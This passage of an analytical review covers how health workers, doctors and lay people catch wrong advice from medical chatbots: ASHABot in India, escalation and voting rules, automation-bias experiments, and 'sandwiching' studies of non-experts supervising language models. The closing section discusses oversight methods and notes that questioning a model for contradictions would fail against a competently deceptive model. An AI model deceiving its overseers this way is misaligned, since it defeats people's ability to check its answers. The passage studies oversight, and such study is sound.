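| Doctors' answers | 88% | 22 | 4 |
| Community health officers' answers | 94% | 21 | 2 |
| Nurse-midwives' answers | 96% | 17 | 1 |
| First doctor's own knowledge | 94% | 63 | 6 |
| Second doctor's own knowledge | 85% | 100 | 5 |

The second doctor also seems to have given 35 answers a middle score. Fewer than half of the 50 answers counted in each of the LLM's comparisons, so the apparent closeness to nurse-midwives is based on 17 answers. The doctors' ratings are more useful, and suggest that 5% to 10% of the answers were clearly wrong, compared with the field workers' 3%.

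### Nineteen answers to 264 questions

Twenty ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives used ASHABot for 107 days in 2024, and the researchers interviewed 28 of them after two months. The chatbot answered 1,348 clinical questions by itself. It passed 264 to the nurse-midwives, who reached a consensus on 19. Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHA had usually found the answer elsewhere.

Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* describes a later roll-out to 869 ASHAs and says nurses' answers come back "within hours". The later system may be faster, and a few very long delays probably inflated the trial's average. But the bigger problem in the trial was that 93% of the forwarded questions got no consensus answer.

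The software sent nurse-midwives 6,915 requests to take a question, and they accepted 22% of them. They received no pay or other incentive for the extra work. Some found the questions too basic, a reaction ASHAs had feared from their supervisors. Others could not answer without more information. One nurse-midwife skipped a question about how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, because the answer depends on the pregnancy and the chatbot gave her no way to ask about it.

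The nurse-midwives were also afraid of being held accountable. Most ignored questions they could not answer rather than admit it on record. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said. The software relayed their answers anonymously, and a few felt that pooling answers reduced their personal liability, but this evidently did not reassure them enough. The chatbot also did nothing to help them improve. It thanked them for any reply, even "I do not know", but they wanted to see the correct answer or at least their colleagues' replies.

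Silence from a nurse-midwife is a problem for anyone running such a system, because it could mean that the nurse-midwife was busy, found the question unclear or did not know the answer, and each of these needs a different response. Letting nurse-midwives decline privately and give a reason would at least show which it was.

### Wrong answers that never reach a nurse-midwife

Even perfect nurse-midwives could have answered only the questions passed to them, so the chatbot's wrong answers would have gone uncorrected. If the chatbot replies "I don't know" to a share q of questions, and a share e of its other answers are wrong, then wrong answers make up (1−q)e of all replies. In the field trial, q was 16.4%. At the error rates from the pilot (3%) and the first doctor's ratings (9.5%), between about 40 and 130 of the 1,348 answers would have been wrong. This projection is rough, because ASHAs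 may have asked different questions and the team had improved the knowledge base.

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at the eye hospital rejected 319 of 1,797 answers under the old rule. Only 145 of those were "I don't know", so under ASHABot's rule the other 174 would have gone out uncorrected. Most were probably not dangerous, since experts' corrections mainly added information, and some reflected personal preference, such as whether a patient should wait three weeks or a month before using a sewing machine. The old rule had gaps too, because experts never responded to 131 answers.

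Without an expert's check, the ASHA has to catch the error herself. In about 15 minutes of training for the trial, she was warned that answers might be wrong and advised to report errors and ask her nurse-midwife if unsure. ASHAs tested the chatbot at first with questions whose answers they knew, but they checked less as it kept giving answers they thought were correct. The "I don't know" replies added to their trust, because the ASHAs took them as a sign that the chatbot would say when it did not have an answer. That inference is reasonable for gaps in the knowledge base but not for mistakes in it. Only one of the ASHAs interviewed reported any inconsistencies in the chatbot's answers.

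Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested 61 other ASHAs in Rajasthan with mock chatbot replies, half of them deliberately wrong. On routine questions the ASHAs said they would follow 85% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones. On harder questions they accepted 62% of the wrong ones.

When the chatbot gave its advice as a story about a fellow ASHA, participants accepted 90% of the wrong answers to routine questions and all of those to harder ones. When it used the formal voice of the health department, they accepted 9% and 7%, though that amounts to about two answers out of 25. Some said the official tone made them stop and compare the advice with their training. ASHABot's effect is hard to predict from this, because its display name means "a female friend of ASHAs" but its welcome messages stressed its links to the state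 health ministry. In the field trial, the official link seems to have increased trust, since one ASHA told interviewers that whatever the government says is correct.

The chatbot's errors can also reach the people an ASHA advises. One ASHA showed two hesitant women its answer about a contraceptive injection, and both came for the injection the next morning. The answer appears to have been sound, but a wrong one could have persuaded them just as well. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026), another study in Rajasthan, reports that several ASHAs wanted to play a training chatbot's audio to patients' families, although the researchers had built it only for practising conversations.

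### What a majority of three can add

ASHABot's designers used several nurse-midwives per question because they did not consider one reliable enough. Suppose three of them answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1−p)

At p = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so three together do better than one. At p = 0.4 it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so they do worse. The change from one voter to three is p(1−p)(2p−1), which is positive only if each voter is right more than half the time. More voters make the effect stronger in both directions.

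| Each voter right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 15 right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 79% |
| 70% | 78% | 95% |

The relevant p is the nurse-midwives' accuracy on the questions the chatbot forwards, which could be much lower than their overall accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each nurse-midwife is right 90% of the time on six questions in ten and 40% of the time on the other four. Each one's average is still 70%, but the majority of three is now right only 72% of the time. If all three had learned the same wrong things, the majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as one nurse-midwife alone.

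The risk is a little lower for open questions, because people who guess wrongly may give different answers. If three answers all differ, the software asks more people. A wrong answer is accepted only when several people give it, so common misconceptions are a bigger danger than individual mistakes.

The field trial contains a likely example. The chatbot advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. An ASHA who believed in taking them at night after food asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her. Ramjee and colleagues count the chatbot as right, though the nurse-midwife's advice had some merit, because iron is better absorbed without food but can upset the stomach. If the other nurse-midwives believed the same as she did, a vote among them would have given the same answer with more apparent authority.

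The votes were also not always independent. Two nurse-midwives who were neighbours discussed questions together and answered on each other's phones. This may have improved their answers, since they also looked things up, but two votes from one conversation provide little more evidence than one. AI could make the problem worse, because three voters who consult the same chatbot could all give the same wrong answer. ARMMAN's *Q3 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) describes a chatbot that the Indian non-profit is introducing for nurse-midwives themselves.

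### When the LLM may know more than the supervisor

In Rwanda, LLMs answered health workers' questions better than the clinicians who might have advised them. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*, 101 community health workers recorded questions about typical patients. General practitioners, senior nurses and five LLMs answered them, and six senior doctors rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and local context. On a five-point scale, Gemini-2 averaged 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners, and all five LLMs beat the clinicians on every criterion. In Kinyarwanda, the local language, four models scored 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians, while the fifth produced nothing usable.

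More training made little difference among the clinicians. General practitioners scored 3.38 and nurses 3.28 for leaving out important information, the measure on which clinicians compared worst with the LLMs. So moving a question up one level may achieve less than one would expect from the hierarchy.

The raters apparently preferred the LLMs' longer, more structured answers, which may have exaggerated the gap. ASHAs may not share that preference. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) reports that Indian civil society organisations found ASHAs preferred concise replies, though some ASHAs in the ASHABot trial liked the chatbot's detail and complained that nurse-midwives were too brief. Nurses had also removed 1,534 of the 7,143 Rwandan questions for reasons such as missing information or inaudible recordings. The questions ASHABot forwards include ones like these.

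The Rwandan averages therefore don't show who should answer the 264 questions. ASHABot's "I don't know" means only that its documents lack an answer. If GPT-4 hadn't been restricted to those documents, it might have given a good answer or invented one. Nobody has compared an unrestricted LLM, nurse-midwives and doctors on the forwarded questions, although such a study would be cheap.

A nurse-midwife can still be the right person to ask when she knows less medicine than the LLM. One ASHA asked the chatbot three times for a list of hospitals offering free treatment under a government scheme. A local supervisor may know which hospitals these are, and she can also ask what the ASHA meant or examine the patient. A phone call would work better for this than three anonymous text replies. For a medical question that the guidelines don't cover, asking someone with more training makes more sense.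 When the chatbot could not tell one ASHA whether a little too much iron syrup would harm an infant, she asked a community health officer.

Doctors could have answered all the forwarded questions in a trial of this size, about two and a half a day. At the same rate, 869 ASHAs would produce about 107 a day, enough to need paid staff. Using doctors would also help the knowledge base grow, because 19 consensus answers in 107 days gave the team little to add to it. At the eye hospital, where experts' corrections were used to update the knowledge base, the share of answers the experts rated accurate and complete rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four.

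None of this would catch the chatbot's wrong answers to questions it doesn't pass on. A system can escalate the most urgent cases according to the danger to the patient. PROMPTS, a Kenyan text-message service for pregnant women, flags users who may need immediate care, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). A woman who reports heavy bleeding needs a clinic even if the LLM can answer her question. For routine questions, doctors could check a random sample to measure how often the chatbot is wrong and identify which documents need correcting. At the Rwandan study's reduced rate, checking 2% of the answers would cost about $270,000 a year, instead of $13 million for all of them.

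## Experiments on who notices wrong medical advice

The field trials in Nairobi, Kano and Rajasthan didn't control when the AI was wrong, so they can't separate the effects of a worker's lack of knowledge from those of a poor note or a missing drug. In an experiment, researchers can give the same kind of wrong advice to people with different amounts of training and count how many right answers each group loses. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, giving AI advice about skin images to 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. They concluded that wrong advice misled the lay people but not the doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The conclusion about lay people is much better supported than the one about doctors.

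### Two tasks and four displays

The lay people had to decide whether a photograph showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They first read a short guide to the warning signs, such as an irregular border or several colours, and answered practice questions. Each then judged 12 images. The AI was wrong about two of them.

The doctors had a harder task. For each of 12 images, they entered up to three possible diagnoses, with no information about the patient. As they typed, the text box offered matching names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most images showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a rare lymphoma of the skin. On average, the AI was right about 9.5 of the 12 images.

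The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the AI's prediction and its level of confidence
- the prediction with a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced it most
- the prediction with three similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the prediction with a short explanation written by an LLM (GPT-4V)

A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V to explain it, whether it was right or wrong. They told GPT-4V to list only reasons it was certain of, and they acknowledge that this may have made its explanations sound more confident.

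The researchers also varied when participants saw the advice. Some participants gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and answered again. The others saw the advice from the start and later reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

### Lay people and the LLM's explanations

With the AI's help, lay people's overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the AI's own 83.3%. But their accuracy fell on the images that the AI got wrong.

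| Display | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

If people found both kinds of image equally hard without help, those with LLM explanations ended up right about 83% of the time when the AI was right and 49% when it was wrong. The second figure is no better than tossing a coin. (The images that fool an AI are probably harder for people too, so the true figure may be lower.)

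Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The difference between the LLM explanation and the bare prediction was not statistically significant for either correct or wrong advice alone. But the gap between the effects of correct and wrong advice was about 11 points wider with the LLM explanation, a significant difference (p = 0.032). People seem to have followed the advice more often without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

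On average accuracy alone, the LLM explanation still comes out best. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, the explanation is worth having as long as

(1−e) × 4.8 > e × 6.5

which holds until the AI is wrong in about 42% of cases. This assumes that people would go on following the explanations as readily if they saw more errors, which is doubtful. But for an AI that is usually right, the display that makes people most accurate is also the one that makes them the worst safeguard against its errors.

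Average accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. Almost all of the improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, so the AI mainly stopped people from worrying about harmless moles. For melanomas, accuracy changed by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

A lay person can check a false explanation against the image and still not see that it is wrong. In one example, the AI labelled an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was based partly on the mole's asymmetry: "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person who looks back at the picture will see that this is true. She also needs to know that benign moles can be asymmetrical, which she will not have learned from the guide to warning signs. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented features. More often, they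 cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

### Doctors with few right answers to lose

Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues call this resilience, but the doctors had little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images. The lay people had only two answers to choose from and started at about 70%, so they could fall much further. (The researchers themselves warn against comparing the two tasks directly.)

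The doctors' result is based on few cases. If half of the 153 doctors gave their own answer first, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, they saw about 190 wrong predictions in all. At an initial accuracy of 11.5%, they would have started with the right diagnosis in about 22 of those cases, spread over four displays. Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor swaps one wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis, so some doctors may have often followed bad advice without their scores changing.

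The doctors also ignored a great deal of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right for about 33% of images, although the AI was right for about 79%. They therefore put the right diagnosis first in at most 42% of the cases where the AI had suggested it, and that upper limit assumes they were never right when the AI was wrong. The right diagnosis was among their three for about 60% of all images. Apparently many added the AI's suggestion to their list but kept their own idea at the top. These doctors' own first ideas were usually wrong, so they had less reason for that caution than a dermatologist might.

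Explanations did not correct this under-reliance. The doctors gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the LLM explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. The explanations did seem to help doctors judge their own answers, as the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with LLM explanations and 0.08 without AI. For lay people, LLM explanations weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong. An escalation rule such as "ask for help when you are unsure" fails if people feel sure of the answers they have wrongly accepted.

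Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same images as the doctors, to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only on images the AI also got right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037).

However, this definition would also count someone as deferential if they never looked at the AI's advice but misdiagnosed every image the AI got wrong. A doctor with an accuracy of 11.5% would do that about three times out of four. The measure therefore mixes a tendency to follow the AI with an inability to diagnose. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the people who most need help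 are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but weaker participants would have been more likely to be classed as deferential even if nobody had listened to the AI.

### Testing an explanation against a diagnosis

As a mechanism, Xu proposes that experts and non-experts use an AI's explanation differently. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu describes a clinician who "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training, while a non-expert uses the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

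This is plausible, but having a diagnosis in mind can't protect people by itself. The lay people who lost 21 points had given their own answer before they saw the explanation, but they lacked the knowledge to test the explanation. A doctor who tests good advice against a wrong diagnosis may reject it, which would explain why so many doctors in the study rejected good advice. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, also appears in laboratory tests of people supervising language models.

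If this mechanism is right, seeing the advice first should also do harm, because people have no chance to form their own view. The evidence for this is weak. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only half a point for lay people and two points for doctors, and both differences could be due to chance. When the advice came first, the share of deferential people was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among doctors with LLM explanations, but the effect of order was not significant for either group after adjustment.

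Accounts of the study differ on how much the timing of the advice matters. The preprint's abstract claims that both groups had worse outcomes when wrong advice came first, and Columbia DBMI describes the timing as mattering almost as much as expertise. The abstract of the *Nature Medicine* version, as it appears in a Stanford University publications list, claims only that early advice "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The Kano health workers always wrote their plans before seeing the AI's suggestions, but they followed about a third of the bad ones. Writing down an answer first is still worth doing, because it gives workers practice and lets a supervisor see what the AI changed.

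If experts use explanations to check advice, specialists should benefit from them more than primary care doctors do. Two experiments suggest that they do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was small, and while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse.

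The other is a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists, reported by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard, briefer answer. However, GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), so part of the advantage may have come from better advice rather than the explanation.

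Spitzer's and Xu's explanations were also produced differently. Spitzer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work out the diagnosis, so its explanation could reveal a flaw in its reasoning. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V a finished diagnosis and asked for reasons to support it. An explanation written this way gives readers little chance of finding a mistake in the diagnosis, because the mistake was made before the explanation was written. The two kinds of explanation look alike to someone using a commercial product.

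### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

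Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

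These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, accuracy on the three cases with planted errors was about 62%, or 29 points lower than with good advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

Every participant in the trial had taken the training, so the results don't show that it was useless. In KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk about this research, the speaker cites an earlier randomised trial in which AI-literacy training improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. The training may make doctors much better at using an LLM and still leave them vulnerable to its errors. The later trial also doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none.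 The announcement says that accuracy fell relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group also had ChatGPT's advice, without the errors. Some of the doctors who made mistakes might also have made them without any advice.

### Why the results differ

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists showed a similar weakness. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

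These studies disagree with Xu's partly because they make different comparisons. The mammogram and Pakistani figures compare wrong advice with right advice, while Xu and colleagues compare each person's answers before and after advice. The table compares wrong advice with right advice for all of them, using the calculated figure for Pakistan and, for the skin images, the difference between the changes that right and wrong advice produced.

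| Participants | Task | Gap between right and wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms | 60 points |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammograms | 37 points |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | Written cases | 29 points |
| Lay people, LLM explanation | Moles | 35 points |
| Lay people, prediction only | Moles | 23 points |
| Primary care doctors, LLM explanation | Skin diseases | 22 points |
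| Primary care doctors, prediction only | Skin diseases | 35 points |

On this measure, the "resilient" doctors no longer stand out. When they saw only the AI's prediction, the doctors' accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right than the lay people's did. But the gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. The primary care doctors' gap comes almost entirely from the help they got when the AI was right, while the lay people's also includes correct answers they abandoned because of wrong advice. The Pakistani doctors' gap can't be separated into these two parts because there was no unaided group to compare them with.

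How the errors arose also matters. In Pakistan, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into cases that most doctors could solve. Xu's image model made its own mistakes, on images that were probably difficult for doctors too. Doctors get more easy cases right on their own, so wrong advice can lower their accuracy further, but a planted error in an easy case should also be easier to notice. It isn't obvious which design exaggerates the danger. The medium may also matter. An LLM can build a fluent argument from the facts already put into words in a written case, whereas a doctor looking at a rash can compare the claim with the picture. None of these experiments compared text with images while keeping everything else the same.

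The best way to tell whether expertise protects against wrong advice is to compare people with different levels of expertise on the same task. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their inexperienced colleagues but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. In a study of 20 radiology residents who judged written breast-imaging cases, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a strong protective effect of more training (odds ratio 0.09), which the researchers want confirmed in a larger group. Expertise in the task therefore probably reduces the harm from wrong advice considerably but doesn't eliminate it. This is discouraging for the health workers in Kano, who have far less training than even the less experienced radiologists. The problem also occurs outside experiments, as harmful advice ended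 up in clinical officers' notes in Kenya.

People may also be unable to tell when advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. The weakest students gained most, but they also had the most room to improve, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered the case without the chatbot.

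People with little training catch some errors. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to struggle with atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the images on which participants most often beat it. That is mildly encouraging for escalation, because an odd-looking image may be enough to make a health worker ask for help. But these are selected examples, and the same participants often missed subtler disease that the AI caught.

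### When the person has to describe the problem

In the experiments so far, the AI received the image or the case directly, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot about symptoms has to describe them first. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a study of this in which 1,298 people were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they liked. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name a likely condition and decide what to do, for example see a general practitioner or go to hospital.

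| | LLMs alone | People using the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | fewer than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | fewer than 44.2% |

People using an LLM did no better than the control group at naming the condition or choosing a course of action. The gap between their results and those of the LLMs alone was largest for naming the condition, which the LLMs got right almost every time. Even perfect communication would not have ensured the right course of action, because the LLMs alone were wrong about it in 44% of cases.

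The University of Oxford, whose researchers led the study, identifies two failures on the user's side. People often didn't know what information the LLM needed, and they struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. Participants had the facts in the scenario they had read, but lacked the medical knowledge to see which ones mattered. The LLMs also gave very different answers to slightly different wordings.

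A low final score doesn't show whether the LLM failed to name a relevant condition or the person failed to adopt it. Leaving aside right answers that people reach by themselves, the final accuracy is the chance that the LLM names a relevant condition while talking with a person, multiplied by the chance that the person then adopts it. A result of 34.5% could mean that the LLM named the condition in 95% of conversations and people adopted it in 36% of those, or that the LLM named it in 43% and people adopted it in 80% of those. In the first case people need help judging the answer, and in the second the LLM needs to ask better questions. Researchers can tell which case applies by checking each transcript for the first mention of the right condition.

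In a related test, the Kano researchers gave their LLM the physician's observations, which removed only a small part of the bad advice. But the health workers there had learned to take a history, and members of the public have not. Missing facts are therefore likely to be a bigger problem for a patient using a chatbot alone than for a patient whose health worker uses it.

Photographs avoid much of the difficulty because the user doesn't have to describe the problem in words. In a randomised study in *JAMA Dermatology*, which Lutton (2026) summarises, people using an AI tool on images of skin problems named the right condition 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for people using web searches. But even when a panel of dermatologists secretly supplied the tool's answers, people named the right condition only 36.2% of the time. The AI tool also did not improve people's understanding of what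 to do next, which is more important for most patients than naming the condition.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct evidence supports attaching a warning to each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial in the same format as the Pakistani one. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each case. The rating was the average of those given by three LLMs from different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

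The warnings work only if the other LLMs detect the error. This is easier when a researcher has inserted the error into an otherwise sound answer than when all the models lack the same knowledge or rely on the same incomplete note. The average score also doesn't show whether a red light made some doctors reject good advice. For a less trained overseer, a warning would give her a reason to doubt the advice but no better plan. In a clinic, it might be more useful as a prompt to call someone else.

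Researchers have also tested explanations of the AI's advice, and the results depend on the user. When the AI was wrong, lay people in Xu's experiment lost the least, 14.6 points, if they saw only its prediction. Xu and colleagues suggest showing similar images instead of fluent text, because the images encourage people to compare. In their experiment, similar images did less harm than LLM explanations but slightly more than no explanation.

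### Remedies that remain suggestions

Zewe reports the idea of having users commit to a diagnosis first and then having the AI point out other conditions to consider, instead of giving a verdict. None of these studies tested that combination. The closest evidence, from Spitzer's experiment, is discouraging. Radiologists who received a list of five possible diagnoses were only 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that could be chance. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* adds that the lists increased the risk of following incorrect suggestions. But those radiologists did not have to commit to an answer first, and GPT-4's top suggestion was right in only 65% of cases.

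Xu and colleagues also want systems to adapt to the user, for example by asking a deferential person how confident she is before she finalises a diagnosis. The software would have to identify deferential users, but the measure in their study can't reliably distinguish them from people who simply find the task hard. Hayden and colleagues propose that teachers discuss AI-assisted cases with students afterwards, but their study did not compare this with anything else.

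Xu also suggests asking a second person whenever the AI substantially changes someone's first answer. This doesn't depend on the overseer noticing anything, and software that records both answers could request the second opinion automatically. Hayden's results give a rough idea of the workload. To find the 26 students whom the AI had made less accurate, a reviewer would have had to check all 91 whose accuracy changed, plus any who changed their ranking without becoming more or less accurate. The rule would miss cases where the AI agreed with a person's initial mistake, because the first and final answers would match.

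## Laboratory tests of non-experts supervising language models

In the experiments on medical advice, researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the AI's errors. AI safety researchers also worry about tasks where a person must supervise an AI system and nobody available knows the answer. They can't directly score how well people supervise AI on these tasks, so they use a substitute called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model by any method they like, without help from experts. The experts only score the results at the end. If the non-experts come close to what experts could have achieved, their method might also work on tasks beyond any expert.

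*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with people without medical training who try to get only sound medical advice from an LLM, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. A health worker using an LLM in a clinic without a doctor is in a similar position, except that no expert scores the advice afterwards.

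### Exam questions and short stories

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test with two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. One set came from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other was about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read; participants had five minutes and could question a chatbot that had been given the story. Five people did each task, but the results leave out one person from each group who scored higher alone (84% and 89%) than the model did and so hardly counted as a non-expert.

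| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model clearly beat both the model and people alone, which human-AI teams often fail to do. But most of their wrong answers came with maximum confidence. On the exam questions, the combined vote reached maximum confidence 84 times out of 100, and 19% of those answers were wrong, which accounts for about 16 of the 22 errors. On the stories, about 11 of the 14 errors came with maximum confidence. Sending only the less confident answers to an expert would have caught about six of the 22 errors on the exam questions and three of the 14 on the stories.

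In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to answer correctly when they had more than one exchange with the chatbot. They suspect that people often succeeded by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation supports this. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others from four options scores k + (1−k)/4, so a score of 57% means that k is about 43%. If she keeps those answers and copies the model on the other 57% of questions, where it is right 57% of the time, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, without having to notice any of the model's mistakes. Bowman's participants also scored 75%. The calculation assumes that she can tell which answers she knows, and that the model does as well on the questions she doesn't know as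 on the others.

For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, less than the 77% that participants achieved. They may have done better by asking the chatbot for quotations and looking them up in the text, which anyone who can read can do.

### Two studies of confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues studied what happens when people can't rely on their own knowledge. They chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), each with two possible answers. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

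In the first study, each of 192 people recruited online answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question. All received the questioning strategies that had seemed to help Bowman's participants. Before the conversation, half also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Half knew they could earn a bonus for good questioning, but this made no significant difference.

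Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model every time. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests showed no overall benefit from the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, participants who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but this result needs to be replicated.

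According to the published figures, the model was wrong on one question per participant, 192 in total, and participants got 72 of those right. On the other 576 questions, where the model was right, they rejected about 100 of its answers. In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, the chatbot had produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had got it to contradict itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Questioning therefore exposed or corrected about one in five of the model's 192 errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail with a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

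The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions each. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The list did not help. People who had it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%). This disadvantage disappeared among the last 39, who earned $15 for each right answer and had a more flexible time limit. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would point a non-expert in a useful direction. The list made people less inclined to move towards GPT-4's right answers but did not change how much they moved towards its wrong ones.

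In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because people may take support for any claim in an explanation as support for its conclusion. That is probably part of the reason, but GPT-4's errors may also be concentrated on questions where online sources are misleading. This is hard to rule out because only a small group did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

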